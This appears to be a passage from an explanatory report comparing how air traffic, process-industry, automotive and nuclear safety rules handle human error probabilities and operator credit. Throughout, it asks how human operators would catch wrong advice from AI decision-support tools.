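HEP = 0.005 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 0.09

The controller would miss the wrong altitude about one time in 11, nearly six times the permitted rate. This result depends heavily on the assessed proportions, which are a matter of judgement. The HEP ranges from 0.0099, which meets the provider's limit, when all three are at the minimum of 0.05, to 0.825 when all three are at 1. CARA's formula lacks a correction like SPAR-H's, so several severe conditions can raise a high base value above 1, and the analyst then has to cap the result.

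The maximum effects have a weaker basis than the task types. Many of the base values for the task types come from air traffic data, but these multipliers largely do not. Gibson and Kirwan took them from existing methods, including HEART and SPAR-H, as a short-term solution, and advise caution with some of them.

For AI advice, CARA's gaps matter more than its values. None of the 13 task types involves judging a recommendation. "Trust in system" is one of the 22 conditions, but it is one of four with no value, so an analyst who suspects that controllers rely too much on a tool can record the problem but cannot calculate its effect. "Unreliable instrumentation" has a maximum effect of 1.6, compared with SPAR-H's factor of 50 for missing or misleading instruments, although the two conditions are not quite the same. Gibson and Kirwan explain that their method focuses on general features of performance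 rather than errors of commission, such as issuing a harmful instruction because a tool recommended it.

### Three safety cases

Gibson and Kirwan tried CARA on three real safety cases and produced 27 assessments. The cases covered a landing guidance system, a display showing the position and identity of aircraft at an aerodrome, and an aerodrome procedure for low visibility using future equipment. They picked cases that already contained some numbers for human error, so the trial can't show how many safety cases included such numbers.

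For the landing system, Gibson and Kirwan compared CARA with an earlier HEART analysis of 13 tasks. One task was assigning an approach to an aircraft when the controller's display shows the wrong status, which is fairly close to acting on bad advice. The two methods usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The HEART analysts had fitted every task into two generic types, whereas CARA used six, which left the analyst less to adjust afterwards. Gibson and Kirwan call the agreement a positive sign but not a test of reliability. They are right, because CARA is built on HEART's framework and the two could easily share the same errors. Also, six of the 13 tasks were performed by pilots, and CARA did not yet have task types for pilots.

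The aerodrome display needed more preparation because the original analysts had used expert judgement to estimate errors for broad tasks. CARA's task types are narrower, so Gibson and Kirwan first had to break the tasks down with simple fault trees. In this case and the low-visibility one, some HEPs went up and others went down. The most useful result for the display's design was how much a dedicated sound and visual alarm would improve the controller's response, which the earlier judgements had not shown. In CARA's table, the error probability for responding to a visual change is more than 300 times that for a trusted alarm. The alarm is clearly better even if both values are several times too high or too low.

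Gibson and Kirwan argue for using numbers mainly because numbers would give human factors specialists more influence. The engineers who write a safety case work with failure rates, and qualitative advice is hard to compare with anything else in the model. Gibson and Kirwan accept that some of their colleagues doubt whether human performance fits into fault trees at all.

People working on AI still have such doubts. Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues argue in *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation* that fault trees are unsuitable for analysing human performance because they represent dependencies and changing situations poorly. They are discussing the standard safety process for aircraft, but the objection also applies to controllers. A controller who has accepted ten good recommendations approaches the eleventh differently, and a fault tree with one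 fixed human error probability (HEP) cannot represent this change.

### The present rule: risk or a proxy

The binding rules are now in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/373* (2017), which has applied since January 2020. ATS.OR.205 requires a provider to assess the safety of any change to its "functional system" (its people, procedures and equipment) and to support the result with a documented argument. ATS.OR.210 requires the provider to judge the change against safety criteria that it chooses and justifies itself, so it no longer has to start from a single European accident figure.

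The details are in *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Guidance Material (GM) to Part-ATS* (2017), published by EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. The guidance material explains the rule with examples and ranks below the acceptable means of compliance. According to the acceptable means of compliance, the risk analysis must be objective "whether risk is expressed numerically or not". A provider can state its criteria as levels of risk, other measures related to risk, or a mixture.

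A provider that expresses its criteria as risk comes close to needing a human error probability (HEP). According to the guidance material, it should account for the probability that each mitigation fails. When the mitigation is a controller noticing a problem, that probability is an HEP, whether or not the provider uses the term. The provider could still use a qualitative category or expert judgement, and EASA does not prescribe CARA or any other method.

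The alternative is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for risk. EASA requires that the proxy have a justifiable causal link to the harm, that it be separate enough from other proxies to treat independently, and that the provider be able to measure it, in numbers or otherwise, with adequate certainty. The provider doesn't have to work out how many accidents a given change in the proxy would cause.

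EASA's two worked examples both involve controllers. In the first, flicker from the blades of a new wind farm near an aerodrome distracts controllers in the tower. Darker glass would reduce the flicker but also make aircraft harder to see. The provider simulates the tower with different kinds of glass and measures how often controllers fail to detect events on the ground. Even the best glass leaves the error rate higher than it was before the wind farm, so the provider has to compensate elsewhere, for instance with better radar. But it can't add a change in error rate to a change in accident risk, so any argument that one outweighs the other is subjective. EASA acknowledges this as the main drawback of proxies.

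The second example is more like introducing an AI tool. A control tower switches from paper to electronic strips, which controllers use to track flights. An error with a strip could lead to an enormous number of outcomes, depending on the weather, the traffic and the runways in use, so calculating the accident risk would take great effort. EASA suggests two proxies instead. One is the time controllers spend looking down, which the provider measures with cameras and eye-trackers while controllers handle the same traffic with paper and then with electronic strips. A suitable criterion is that this time doesn't rise significantly. The other is the fraction of aircraft assigned the wrong departure route, for which EASA's sample criterion is a fall of more than 20%.

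That criterion limits an error rate, so it is much like requiring an HEP, but only as a comparison. Comparison helps because any bias in the simulator may affect both conditions equally. Even so, if controllers assign the wrong route to 1% of departures with paper strips, a conventional test needs about 35,000 departures with each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 0.8%. A busy airport handles that many in a few months, but no simulator exercise will. EASA therefore suggests analysing the causes of errors before the change and counting reported errors afterwards, although it elsewhere lists underreporting as a source of uncertainty.

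On either route, the provider has to take uncertainty into account when comparing results with the criteria. In the altitude example, the base HEP of 0.005 for an active search meets the limit of 0.0155, but CARA's upper bound of 0.02 exceeds it. The provider should then reduce the risk, get better data, or both.

A human error probability (HEP) for the controller is therefore permitted but not required. It becomes hard to avoid only when the provider chooses to calculate risk and counts on the controller to reduce it. It is difficult to establish whether controller HEPs are common. Kirwan and colleagues wrote in 2008 that European safety cases by then required quantified assessments, but the present rule is more flexible. EASA observed in its *Additional acceptable means of compliance and guidance material* (2019) that its existing material covered proxies at length but not classic risk-based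 assessment. It proposed to fill the gap with material drawn partly from SAM, including models of how each type of accident happens. Even under that proposal, a criterion could be either a level of risk or a proxy.

### Adding an AI tool for controllers

A provider might introduce a tool that recommends altitude changes to keep aircraft apart, with the controller accepting or rejecting each recommendation. Regulation 2017/373 requires an assessment of the tool's introduction. EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which is not definitive, adds objectives for the design of such tools.

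The provider has to identify hazards from the tool's failures, such as wrong recommendations, and from its normal operation. For example, controllers might lose track of the traffic because the tool is nearly always right. Training also needs attention, because EASA warns that controllers who have trained on a new system may start to behave differently with the old one before the switch.

The provider must then set safety requirements for people as well as equipment. EASA's examples for people include accuracy, response time, workload and reliability. For equipment, EASA says that a criterion requiring accuracy of 5 metres is incomplete unless it also specifies how reliably the equipment must achieve it, because otherwise the equipment would have to achieve it always, which is impossible. The same reasoning suggests that "the controller shall reject unsafe recommendations" would be a poor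 requirement, and that the provider should specify how often the controller must catch a bad recommendation, although EASA doesn't draw this conclusion.

If the provider calculates risk, it needs the probability that a controller accepts a recommendation given that the recommendation is unsafe, which CARA cannot supply. If it uses a proxy, the obvious choice is the share of unsafe recommendations that controllers accept in a simulator, but this share has no baseline because controllers without the tool receive no recommendations. To compare the old system with the new, the provider needs an outcome common to both, such as the share of conflicts that controllers leave unresolved. That figure averages over good and bad advice, so the provider would do better to measure the acceptance of unsafe recommendations as well.

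It also has to define how it will check, once the tool is in use, that the assumptions in its safety case still hold. Controllers may check the tool's recommendations less after a year of good ones, and accidents and near misses are too rare to reveal this in time. EASA recommends monitoring internal parameters that fail more often than the service as a whole. For this tool, the most informative parameter would be how often controllers accept a recommendation that later proves to have been unsafe.

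## Process plants and cars: capped or banded values for human action

An air traffic provider that calculates risk has to find a human error probability (HEP) for its controllers and defend it. Companies avoid most of that work under the standards for process plants (refineries, chemical works, fuel depots) and for cars. The process industry's standard caps the credit for an operator at one round number, and the car industry's standard sorts drivers' ability to avoid harm into a few broad bands. An engineer then has to show that the case fits under the cap or within the band, which is much easier than choosing between an HEP of 0.02 and one of 0.05.

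### The operator as a protection layer

IEC 61511 is an international standard for the automatic safety systems that shut a process down when something goes wrong. Companies often use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide how reliable such a system must be. The arithmetic is the same as in a nuclear risk assessment, but the analyst takes one accident scenario at a time, uses round numbers and compares the result with a target frequency. Each independent safeguard is called a layer.

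An operator's response to an alarm can count as a layer of protection in LOPA, but only for a limited risk reduction. *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) explains that IEC 61511 allows at most a tenfold reduction for a layer in the basic process control system, the ordinary equipment that runs the plant, and that British guidance defines this system to include the operator's actions. Analysts must therefore assume that the operator's response fails at least once in 10 demands. According to the safety consultancy Kenexis, the limit is in clause 9.3 of the standard, which also restricts how often the control system can count as a layer in one scenario.

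Suppose the level control on a fuel tank fails once in 10 years, and the tank will then overflow unless someone intervenes. (The standard does not let the company assume a rate below 0.00001 dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 11 years.) A separate alarm prompts the operator to close the inlet valve. The company wants no more than one overflow in 5,000 years.

0.1 per year × 0.1 = 0.01 per year

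That is one overflow in 100 years, or 50 times the tolerable rate, so the company needs an automatic shut-off that fails no more than once in 50 demands. IEC 61511 grades these systems by safety integrity level (SIL). SIL 1 covers risk reduction by a factor of 10 to 100, and SIL 2 by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

| Failure probability claimed for the operator's response | Further risk reduction needed | Automatic system |
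|---|---|---|
| 1 (no credit) | 500 | SIL 2 |
| 0.1 (the cap) | 50 | SIL 1 |
| 0.01 | 5 | Below SIL 1 |

The cap keeps the company out of the last row, where a confident estimate of the operator's reliability would replace a properly engineered shut-off.

A company can claim that an alarm and the operator's response together reduce risk by more than a factor of 10. In *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, classes such a combination as a safety instrumented system, the same category as the automatic shut-off, so IEC 61511's requirements for those systems apply.

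The 0.1 failure probability also has to cover the whole chain of sensor, alarm, operator and valve. If the equipment fails 4% of the time, the operator can fail only about 6% of the time. One of the common problems Chambers lists is that studies considered the operator but left out the equipment.

### Conditions for the claim

The layer must be independent of the initial fault and of the other layers, so the same alarm can qualify for one fault and not for another. If the tank overfills because a valve has stuck open, a level alarm still works, but if the level gauge has stuck, an alarm that uses the same gauge won't sound. According to Chambers, HSE would refuse credit when the operator relies on the control system's own sensor and alarm, acts through equipment that belongs to another layer, or has other demands on their time.

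The response must also be enough to prevent the accident without help from another layer. Chambers divides the response into "detect – think – do" and says companies often consider only the first. Suppose the tank overflows 20 minutes after the alarm, and the operator needs two minutes to notice the alarm, five to decide what to do and eight to reach and close the valve. That leaves five minutes to spare, but there may be none if the valve is at the far end of the site. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool that estimates these times, weighs performance shaping factors and indicates whether a probability of 0.1 is justified for a particular alarm.

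An alarm is more likely to work as a layer of protection if it is clear and the operator is trained. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* lists training and the alarm's reliability among the factors that determine the layer's failure probability. It also considers nuisance alarms and alarm floods, in which dozens of alarms may sound together. The company needs records to show that it has addressed these factors. HSE expects alarms that carry safety credit to get more documentation, training, maintenance and testing than ordinary ones.

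Neither HSE nor Chambers discusses AI advice, but the independence condition would apply to it. If software reads the control system's sensors and tells the operator what an alarm means, the "think" step depends on the system the operator is supposed to back up, so a company would struggle to claim the usual credit for that arrangement.

IEC 61511 is a standard, not a law. British health and safety law puts general duties on companies. HSE treats the standard as "relevant good practice" and tells its inspectors to check whether companies have applied it. HSE's guidance does not specify how reliable an operator is, because human reliability methods require expertise and are themselves open to user error.

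### Controllability in cars

ISO 26262 is the car industry's standard for hazards caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems. The National Academies' *Safety Assurance Processes for Automotive Electronics* describes it as voluntary. Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity (how badly it could injure someone), exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter) and controllability. Autonomous Vehicle International explains controllability as the ability of the people in the car to override the automation and avoid injury.

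The three ratings together determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. The table shows how controllability affects the ASIL when the severity and exposure ratings are both highest, as they might be for a fault that jerks the steering at motorway speed.

| Class | Share of drivers who can usually avoid harm | Level required |
|---|---|---|
| C1, simply controllable | 99% or more | B |
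| C2, normally controllable | 90% to 99% | C |
| C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% | D |

Each step down in class lowers the requirement by one level. Class C0, for events that practically everyone can handle, removes the need for an ASIL. Moving from ASIL D to ASIL C raises the maximum target rate for random hardware failures from one in 100 million hours to one in 10 million. A company that shows nine drivers in ten can cope therefore gets a tenfold relaxation, roughly what the process industry grants its operators.

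Controllability is the share of drivers who can control a fault, whereas a human error probability (HEP) is the share of occasions on which a person fails. If 95% of drivers can correct a steering fault, the other 5% may fail every time, and a good driver may still fail occasionally. The relevant drivers are ordinary ones. Siemens' *Safety programming and distributed development required by ISO 26262 (Part 2)* points out that professional test drivers can measure how a car performs but can't represent the range of ability among the public.

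### What 20 drivers prove

To support a C2 rating, an annex to ISO 26262 accepts a test in which 20 drivers out of 20 handle the fault successfully. By the formula for error-free trials, the lowest success rate that this result leaves plausible at 95% confidence is:

0.05^(1/20) = 0.861

The test therefore shows that at least about 86% of drivers can avoid harm (the annex gives 85%), which is below the 90% minimum for C2. Showing 90% with the same confidence would require 29 out of 29 drivers to succeed, and showing the 99% needed for C1 would require 299 out of 299. The annex notes that a driver test for C1 may not be feasible.

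The test is harder to pass than it sounds. If 95% of drivers can control the fault, all 20 will succeed only 36% of the time, so a reasonable design will usually fail. If exactly 90% can, the design will pass about one time in eight. A pass is decent evidence that the fault is not very hard to control, but only weak evidence that more than 90% of drivers can control it.

These figures apply to drivers like those tested, in the same situation. A track test with twenty fresh volunteers can't show how much attention drivers lose over a year of trouble-free lane-keeping.

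### Claims without evidence

A company can adopt a standard value without studying the people it describes. In 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield depot north of London and the vapour exploded. Chambers served on the official group that afterwards assessed the LOPA studies for Britain's bulk fuel storage sites, and saw that analysts had rarely examined the operators' tasks, so nothing supported their error probabilities. They took data from different situations, or from published sources without considering what caused the errors, and some worked entirely from their desks.

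A cap does not prevent this, because it only limits how reliable the company may assume the operator to be, and the real operator may be worse. In the nuclear example, a stressed crew with barely enough time had a human error probability of 0.29. If that were the true figure for the fuel tank, the tank would overflow about once in 1,700 years with the SIL 1 shut-off, instead of once in 5,000. Judging by the mammography experiment, an error probability of 0.1 also looks optimistic when the AI's advice is wrong.

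The methods for checking the claim have also been less available than the number. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2017) reports that a 2012 draft of an industry guideline contained such methods in two appendices, but the version published in 2015 kept only a small fraction of one appendix.

Defenders of the cap can reply that it limits the damage from a bad assumption. If the operator never responds, accidents are 10 times as frequent as calculated when the company has claimed 0.1, but could be 1,000 times as frequent when it has claimed 0.001. The conditions are also easier to inspect than a probability. An inspector can check whether an alarm has its own sensor and time the walk to the valve, but has no comparable way to check whether an HEP is 0.02 or 0.05. Chambers adds that focusing on the number can distract engineers from finding ways to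 prevent the errors. Giving no credit also has a drawback, because, as *Proven Approaches* argues, a person can recognise a false alarm and avoid an unnecessary shutdown.

This reply is convincing only where someone enforces the conditions. HSE may reject a claim if it can verify the evidence only poorly. Without such scrutiny, the 0.1 is just a default. Controllability classes need the same scrutiny, because engineers can assign them by judgement, and an overly optimistic choice weakens the requirements for everything they then design to control that hazard.

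### Driver assistance and the law

ISO 26262 has a further limitation when a driver supervises a system trained on data. Such a system can mistake a pale lorry for open sky even when every component works as designed. Automotive IQ's *Rethinking Autonomous Vehicle Functional Safety Standards* explains that ISO 26262 does not cover hazards that arise without a fault, which fall under a companion document, PAS 21448. ISO has since turned that document into a full standard. A C2 rating for a steering fault therefore shows little about whether drivers will notice that the software has misread the road.

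UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets binding conditions for approving cars with driver control assistance, which steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver remains responsible. It applies in the countries that have adopted it, including EU countries, and sets the same rules for learned and hand-written systems. The manufacturer's safety analysis must cover cases where the system misinterprets its surroundings without a fault, as well as foreseeable misuse by the driver.

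The regulation defines controllability as a measure of the probability that someone can avoid harm once a hazardous condition arises, but the clause that requires controllability contains no figure. The system's actions must remain controllable, allowing for the driver's reaction time. The approval authority assesses the design and checks critical scenarios, such as an object the system has difficulty detecting.

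The numbers in the regulation govern the driver's attention instead. Above 10 km/h, the original version sets these deadlines for a driver who looks away and doesn't respond:

| Time since the driver looked away | Latest permitted response |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Request to look at the road |
| 8 seconds | Stronger request, with sound or vibration |
| 13 seconds | Instruction to take control |
| 18 seconds | Start of an automatic safe stop |

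At 130 km/h, a car covers about 180 metres in five seconds and 650 metres in 18. The system must also ask the driver to hold the wheel after five seconds with hands off, or after 10 if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. Every new car sold in the EU now needs a simpler form of monitoring, a distraction warning system, according to *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars* (Shu, 2026).

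A driver can satisfy all of these checks and still miss the error. According to the introduction to Regulation 171, monitoring detects physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly assess whether the driver is mentally engaged, and drivers are likely to supervise less as the system gets better. Manufacturers must report crashes and the number of times an unresponsive driver triggered an automatic stop. The minimum reporting list does not include how often drivers corrected the system, or failed to when they should have, and an HEP estimate would need this data.

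Meanwhile, the rules are expanding to give the driver less to do. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records the adoption of a second series of amendments. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) lists what they cover, including better driver monitoring and manoeuvres the system starts by itself away from motorways and during hands-free driving. During the drafting, China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group answered that each series added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies. Norway objected that the extensions might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

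The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, has applied the regulation to a learned system. In April 2026 it approved Tesla's FSD Supervised, which Tesla says was trained on billions of kilometres of driving. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla documented compliance with more than 400 requirements under Regulation 171 and exemptions. The exemptions rest on Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval rules. Heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* explains that this article lets a member state approve technology that harmonised rules do not yet cover.

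RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs by RDW and a comparison of Teslas with and without the system. RDW attributes the system's safety to "continuous and strict monitoring of the driver" and has changed reporting from yearly to monthly. It also cites 24 million kilometres on Dutch roads without a relevant incident, which is statistically compatible with a rate of up to one incident per 8 million kilometres. Because this result is for car and driver together, it could mean that drivers catch nearly every error or that the system has made few dangerous errors so far.

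RDW's explanation gives no figure for the drivers alone, though the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, had asked for something close to one. Its *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) requested measurements of how hands-off driving affects reaction times and asked how RDW had assessed overreliance after weeks or months of use. According to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), EU member states may vote on the system, now called Tesla Assisted Driving, on 15 December 2026.

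## Fire and manual actions in nuclear plants: a demonstrated time margin

A regulator can ask a company to show that its operators have time to spare, instead of asking for an error probability or setting a limit on one. The NRC does this when operators have to help shut down a reactor by hand during a fire.

In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged cables for safety equipment and for its backups, because the cables ran too close together. The NRC responded in 1980 with a binding rule. Where redundant shutdown equipment shares a fire area, the company must separate it with a barrier that withstands fire for three hours, a one-hour barrier plus fire detectors and automatic suppression, or 20 feet of clear space plus detectors and suppression. The rule applies to plants licensed before 1979, and newer plants have similar conditions in their licences.

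In the early 1990s, Thermo-Lag, a widely used barrier material, was found not to resist fire for as long as the rule required. Inspectors later found that some companies had neither replaced it nor separated the equipment, and were instead relying on operators to go out into the plant and open valves or pull fuses. In 2002 the NRC told companies that this broke the rule unless they had an approved exemption. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), which represents the industry, replied that the practice was widespread and older than the Thermo-Lag problem.

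The NRC expected many exemption requests and tried to change the rule instead. Its proposal, *Fire Protection Program* (2005), would have made manual actions a fourth option if they met set criteria and the area had detectors and automatic suppression. The NRC's draft guide DG-1136, *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2005), reported an expert panel's view that operators should have at least twice the time they need.

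The NRC withdrew the proposal after the industry indicated that companies would still need about as many exemptions. It kept the criteria and published them in 2007 in NUREG-1852, *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, as a reference for staff who review exemption requests. NUREG-1852 is not binding. Meeting its criteria doesn't guarantee an exemption, because staff also consider the area's other fire protection.

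### Feasible and reliable

An action is feasible if operators can complete it in the time available, and one success in three attempts would be enough to show this. The action is reliable if different crews can repeat it under somewhat varying conditions "with a high success rate".

NEI asked what rate counts as high. The NRC replied that it had deliberately not set a number, and that a company whose case depends on a particular human error probability should use a risk-informed approach instead. NUREG-1852 uses extra time instead of calculating the uncertainties directly.

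The expert panel considered specific numerical goals impractical, though it had a rough target in mind, such as 95% confidence that an action fails no more than once in 100 attempts. By the earlier formula for error-free trials, demonstrating that target would take 299 successes in a row. In its guidance, the NRC asks for at least one successful demonstration by one crew, so the case for reliability depends heavily on the time margin and the conditions attached to it.

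### What the company has to show

The company first calculates how much time operators have to complete the action before the plant can no longer reach or maintain a safe shutdown. It then runs a demonstration, timing a randomly chosen crew at minimum staffing from the first sign of fire to confirmation that the action has succeeded. The company should not pick from only the most recently trained crews or lay out the tools in advance. It should repeat the demonstration periodically for complex actions, such as those that several people must coordinate.

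The company has to consider heat, radiation, lighting, toxic gas and smoke, both along the route and at the valve or cabinet. If smoke could significantly affect visibility, the company should generally claim no credit for the manual action. The equipment also has to survive the fire. For example, a damaged cable can make a motor-driven valve open or close with so much force that nobody can move it by hand afterwards.

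The criterion for indications is the most relevant to AI advice. Operators need enough information to choose the right action and check that it worked. Where necessary, they also need a separate way to detect a false reading. One bad pressure signal can corrupt both the pressure display and a value calculated from that signal, and the two may look normal together.

The remaining criteria require radios that work in a noisy area and, if necessary, through a breathing mask. Keys, ladders and protective clothing must be kept in fixed, known places, and the time spent fetching them or putting them on counts toward the time the action takes. Written procedures and training must cover every action. The person who performs the action must not also be fighting the fire.

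These criteria are easy to satisfy if the action is simple and the crew has several hours. But the NRC accepts that a pass-or-fail evaluation may be impossible for a complex action with only tens of minutes available.

### A timeline with numbers

The panel worked through a fire that could open a reactor's relief valves, the kind of valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island. To prevent this, an operator has to pull the fuses that supply the valves. The panel assumed that a demonstration had produced these times, and that the plant could wait 20 minutes:

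| Step | Minutes | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm and locate the fire | 5 | 5 |
| Brief an operator and hand over the procedure | 1 | 6 |
| Travel to the cabinet | 1 | 7 |
| Find and pull the fuses | 1 | 8 |
| Report to the control room | 1 | 9 |

The crew has 11 minutes to spare. If the company allows for the action taking twice as long as in the demonstration, the crew needs 18 minutes, so the action passes.

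The clock starts at the first sign of fire because this action is preventive. If the crew instead waits for a valve to open, the clock starts when it opens, and the company has to assume that the valve opens at the worst plausible moment. For a preventive action, the company should also include the time needed to close the valves again if the fire could open them before the operator reaches the fuses.

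### Why double the time?

A real fire can delay people in ways that a demonstration does not reproduce. An operator may find a locked door, a stiff handwheel or a corridor full of hoses, or may start from the far side of the plant. People also differ in strength, memory and how they react to smoke or time pressure. The fire may spread faster than expected, but the panel decided that companies should allow for this when they calculate the time available. The margin therefore mainly covers differences between people and delays that the demonstration does not reproduce.

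NRC researchers looked for data they could use to derive a time margin but found none. They knew of a complex task that planners had expected to take 30 minutes but that took nearly 90 in a fairly realistic demonstration. However, that case doesn't show how much longer a task might take in a real fire than in a demonstration.

The NRC therefore asked six experts, who met twice in 2004. For each example, they estimated privately how many minutes to add to the demonstrated time. In the relief valve case, their first answers ranged from 1 to 30 minutes. After they had compared their reasons, the range narrowed to between 9 and 18. The medians below are calculated from their individual answers, using the revised ones for the first case:

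| Action | Demonstrated time | Median time added | Median total, as a multiple of demonstrated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull fuses before the valves open | 9 min | 10 min | 2.1 |
| Pull fuses after the valves open | 4.5 min | 8 min | 2.7 |
| Realign a cooling system | 24 min | 9.5 min | 1.4 |

(In the second case, one expert also counted the time to find the fire, so used a longer starting time.)

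In a fourth case, lasting 32 minutes, the panel added 11 to 27.5 minutes, or 35% to 86%. The NRC rounds this to "roughly 50-100 percent". The panel concluded that a factor of at least 2 would give high confidence that the probability of failure was low. It preferred a multiplier because the same one could apply to short and long tasks.

The experts' answers fit a flat allowance of about ten minutes better than a doubling of the action's time. Doubling adds only 4.5 minutes to the 4.5-minute action, although every expert wanted at least 7.5, and it adds 24 minutes to the 24-minute action, although none wanted more than 22. The evidence is thin, especially because the experts rushed the second case at the end of a meeting and never revised their estimates for it. But it suggests that a factor of 2 is least protective for quick actions. Even in the first case, two of the six experts gave final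 estimates that exceeded the 20 minutes available.

NUREG-1852 presents the factor only as an example. A company can use a smaller margin if its demonstration was realistic or its calculation of the available time was pessimistic, but it has to justify that choice.

### When the operator first follows wrong advice

NUREG-1852 does not discuss AI advice, but the relief valve timeline can illustrate what bad advice would cost. Suppose a diagnostic tool gives the wrong location for the fire. The operator goes to the wrong cabinet, pulls the wrong fuses and reports back after nine minutes. A second trip, including the briefing and report, takes another four:

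20 − 9 − 4 = 7 minutes

The crew has seven minutes to notice the mistake and find the right location, or three if the second trip takes twice as long as it did in the demonstration.

Whether the crew recovers depends on what alerts them to the mistake. The operator's report won't, because the operator did what the control room asked, but an indicator showing that the valves still have power might. If the crew's only other information comes from the same tool, even an hour's margin may not be enough.

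The panel wanted the margin to include some time for correcting errors, assuming that checks would reveal them. A demonstration with correct advice does not test that assumption, because it would show nine minutes used and 11 to spare whether or not the crew could recognise bad advice. To test it, the company would have to give crews wrong advice without warning and time their recovery. Crews that never noticed would have no recovery time, so the company would also need to report the share of crews that failed to notice, which is close to a human error probability.

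### Objections and replies

Much of the industry's criticism was about combining pessimistic assumptions. Companies already assumed severe fires and extensive damage when they worked out which actions they needed, and NUREG-1852 added the assumption that operators would be slow. NEI pointed out that a company could use realistic assumptions to calculate the time available, but had to be far more cautious about the time operators needed. A boiling water reactor owners' group said that nobody could list every locked door, stiff handwheel and dead radio battery. Both groups argued that the NRC was asking for more than it did for other emergencies.

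The NRC answered that the uncertainties were real and that companies could cover them with generous, general time allowances, such as the longest time needed to fetch a key. It also argued convincingly that fires need different treatment because, without the required separation, one fire could disable both sets of equipment, so the manual action has to work. A company that found the analysis too difficult could install the barriers or adopt a risk-informed fire programme.

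NEI also predicted that reviewers would treat the factor of 2 as a requirement, so that a task that realistically takes 30 minutes would need an hour. The NRC said it did not expect this, and noted that the industry had objected to a single fixed margin. NEI's objection was somewhat at odds with its own request for clear acceptance criteria, but it identified a real drawback of flexibility, which is that approval depends more on the reviewer's judgement.

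NEI objected that the panel consisted entirely of NRC staff and contractors. The NRC replied that the members included a former senior reactor operator, two experienced inspectors and a human factors specialist. The reply answers doubts about the panel's competence but not about its independence.

The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), a group critical of nuclear power, objected from the other side, arguing that the NRC was preparing to excuse long-standing violations through a mass of exemptions when it should have enforced the rule. The NRC replied that NUREG-1852 changed no requirements and that it would still judge each exemption separately. This is correct, but it doesn't fully answer NIRS's concern that plants would rely on people instead of physical protection. The NRC itself accepted that manual actions are typically less reliable than barriers.

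NIRS also doubted that any margin could account for thick smoke. The NRC answered that companies must consider smoke when they set the margin. The advice to claim no credit for manual actions where smoke could seriously affect visibility is a stronger safeguard, because extra time does little to help an operator who cannot see the valve.

### Backup for failed digital controls

The NRC applies a similar comparison when operators back up digital protection systems. Redundant channels that run the same software can all fail from the same fault, so a company may propose that operators start the safety equipment by hand. Appendix 18-A of the Standard Review Plan, the NRC's guidance for staff who review licence applications, covers whether these actions can be credited as a backup. The company compares the time available with the time operators need, first by analysis and then with crews on a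 simulator, including during integrated system validation.

The critical condition is again that operators have the information to recognise the automatic system's failure, from displays that still work despite the fault. If an AI adviser takes its data from the failed system, operators could wait for an alert that never comes, so the company should also time crews' responses when the adviser is silent or wrong.

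## NRC human factors review: design process and crew tests

When NRC staff license a control room or approve a change to one, they review how the company designed the displays, procedures, staffing and training, and whether real crews can run the plant with them. Backup actions for digital controls are a small part of this review. The review is based on a regulation, issued after the Three Mile Island accident, that requires a control room design to reflect state-of-the-art human factors principles but does not set a required level of operator performance.

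Staff judge compliance with the help of the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012), or NUREG-0711. It is guidance, and it divides the review into twelve elements:

| Element | What staff look for |
|---|---|
| Programme management | A qualified design team with enough authority |
| Operating experience | Lessons from earlier, similar designs |
| Function allocation | A sensible division of work between people and automation |
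| Task analysis | A list of what people need to see and do |
| Staffing and qualifications | Enough people with the right skills |
| Important human actions | Special attention to the actions that matter most to safety |
| Interface design | Alarms, displays and controls that suit the tasks |
| Procedures | Accurate instructions that are easy to use |
| Training | A programme built around the skills each job needs |
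| Verification and validation | Checks of the design, then tests with crews |
| Design implementation | A finished plant that matches the tested design |
| Performance monitoring | A plan for noticing if performance declines over the years |

Human error probabilities (HEPs) influence this review mainly through the element on important human actions.

### How the risk assessment steers the design

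A company has to list the human actions that matter most to safety. It draws them from its probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) and from conventional accident analyses, which test whether the plant could cope with an assumed fault. If an accident analysis relies on an operator's action, that action goes on the list even if the PRA suggests that it hardly affects the risk. *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model (NUREG-0711) Revision 3* (O'Hara, Higgins and Fleger, 2012) explains that the NRC added the actions from accident analyses to this element of its review in 2012 and changed the element's name from "Human Reliability Analysis" to "Treatment of Important Human Actions".

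Analysts can use two standard measures to find the important actions in a PRA. Risk achievement worth is the accident frequency if the action always fails, divided by the current frequency. Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the current frequency that comes from accidents in which the action fails.

Take the earlier example of a leak, where the frequency of core damage was 0.01 × 0.001 × HEP per year. Suppose all other routes to core damage together add 9.9 in a million per year:

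| HEP | Risk achievement worth | Fussell-Vesely importance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 9.2% |
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 1.0% |
| 0.001 | 2.0 | 0.1% |

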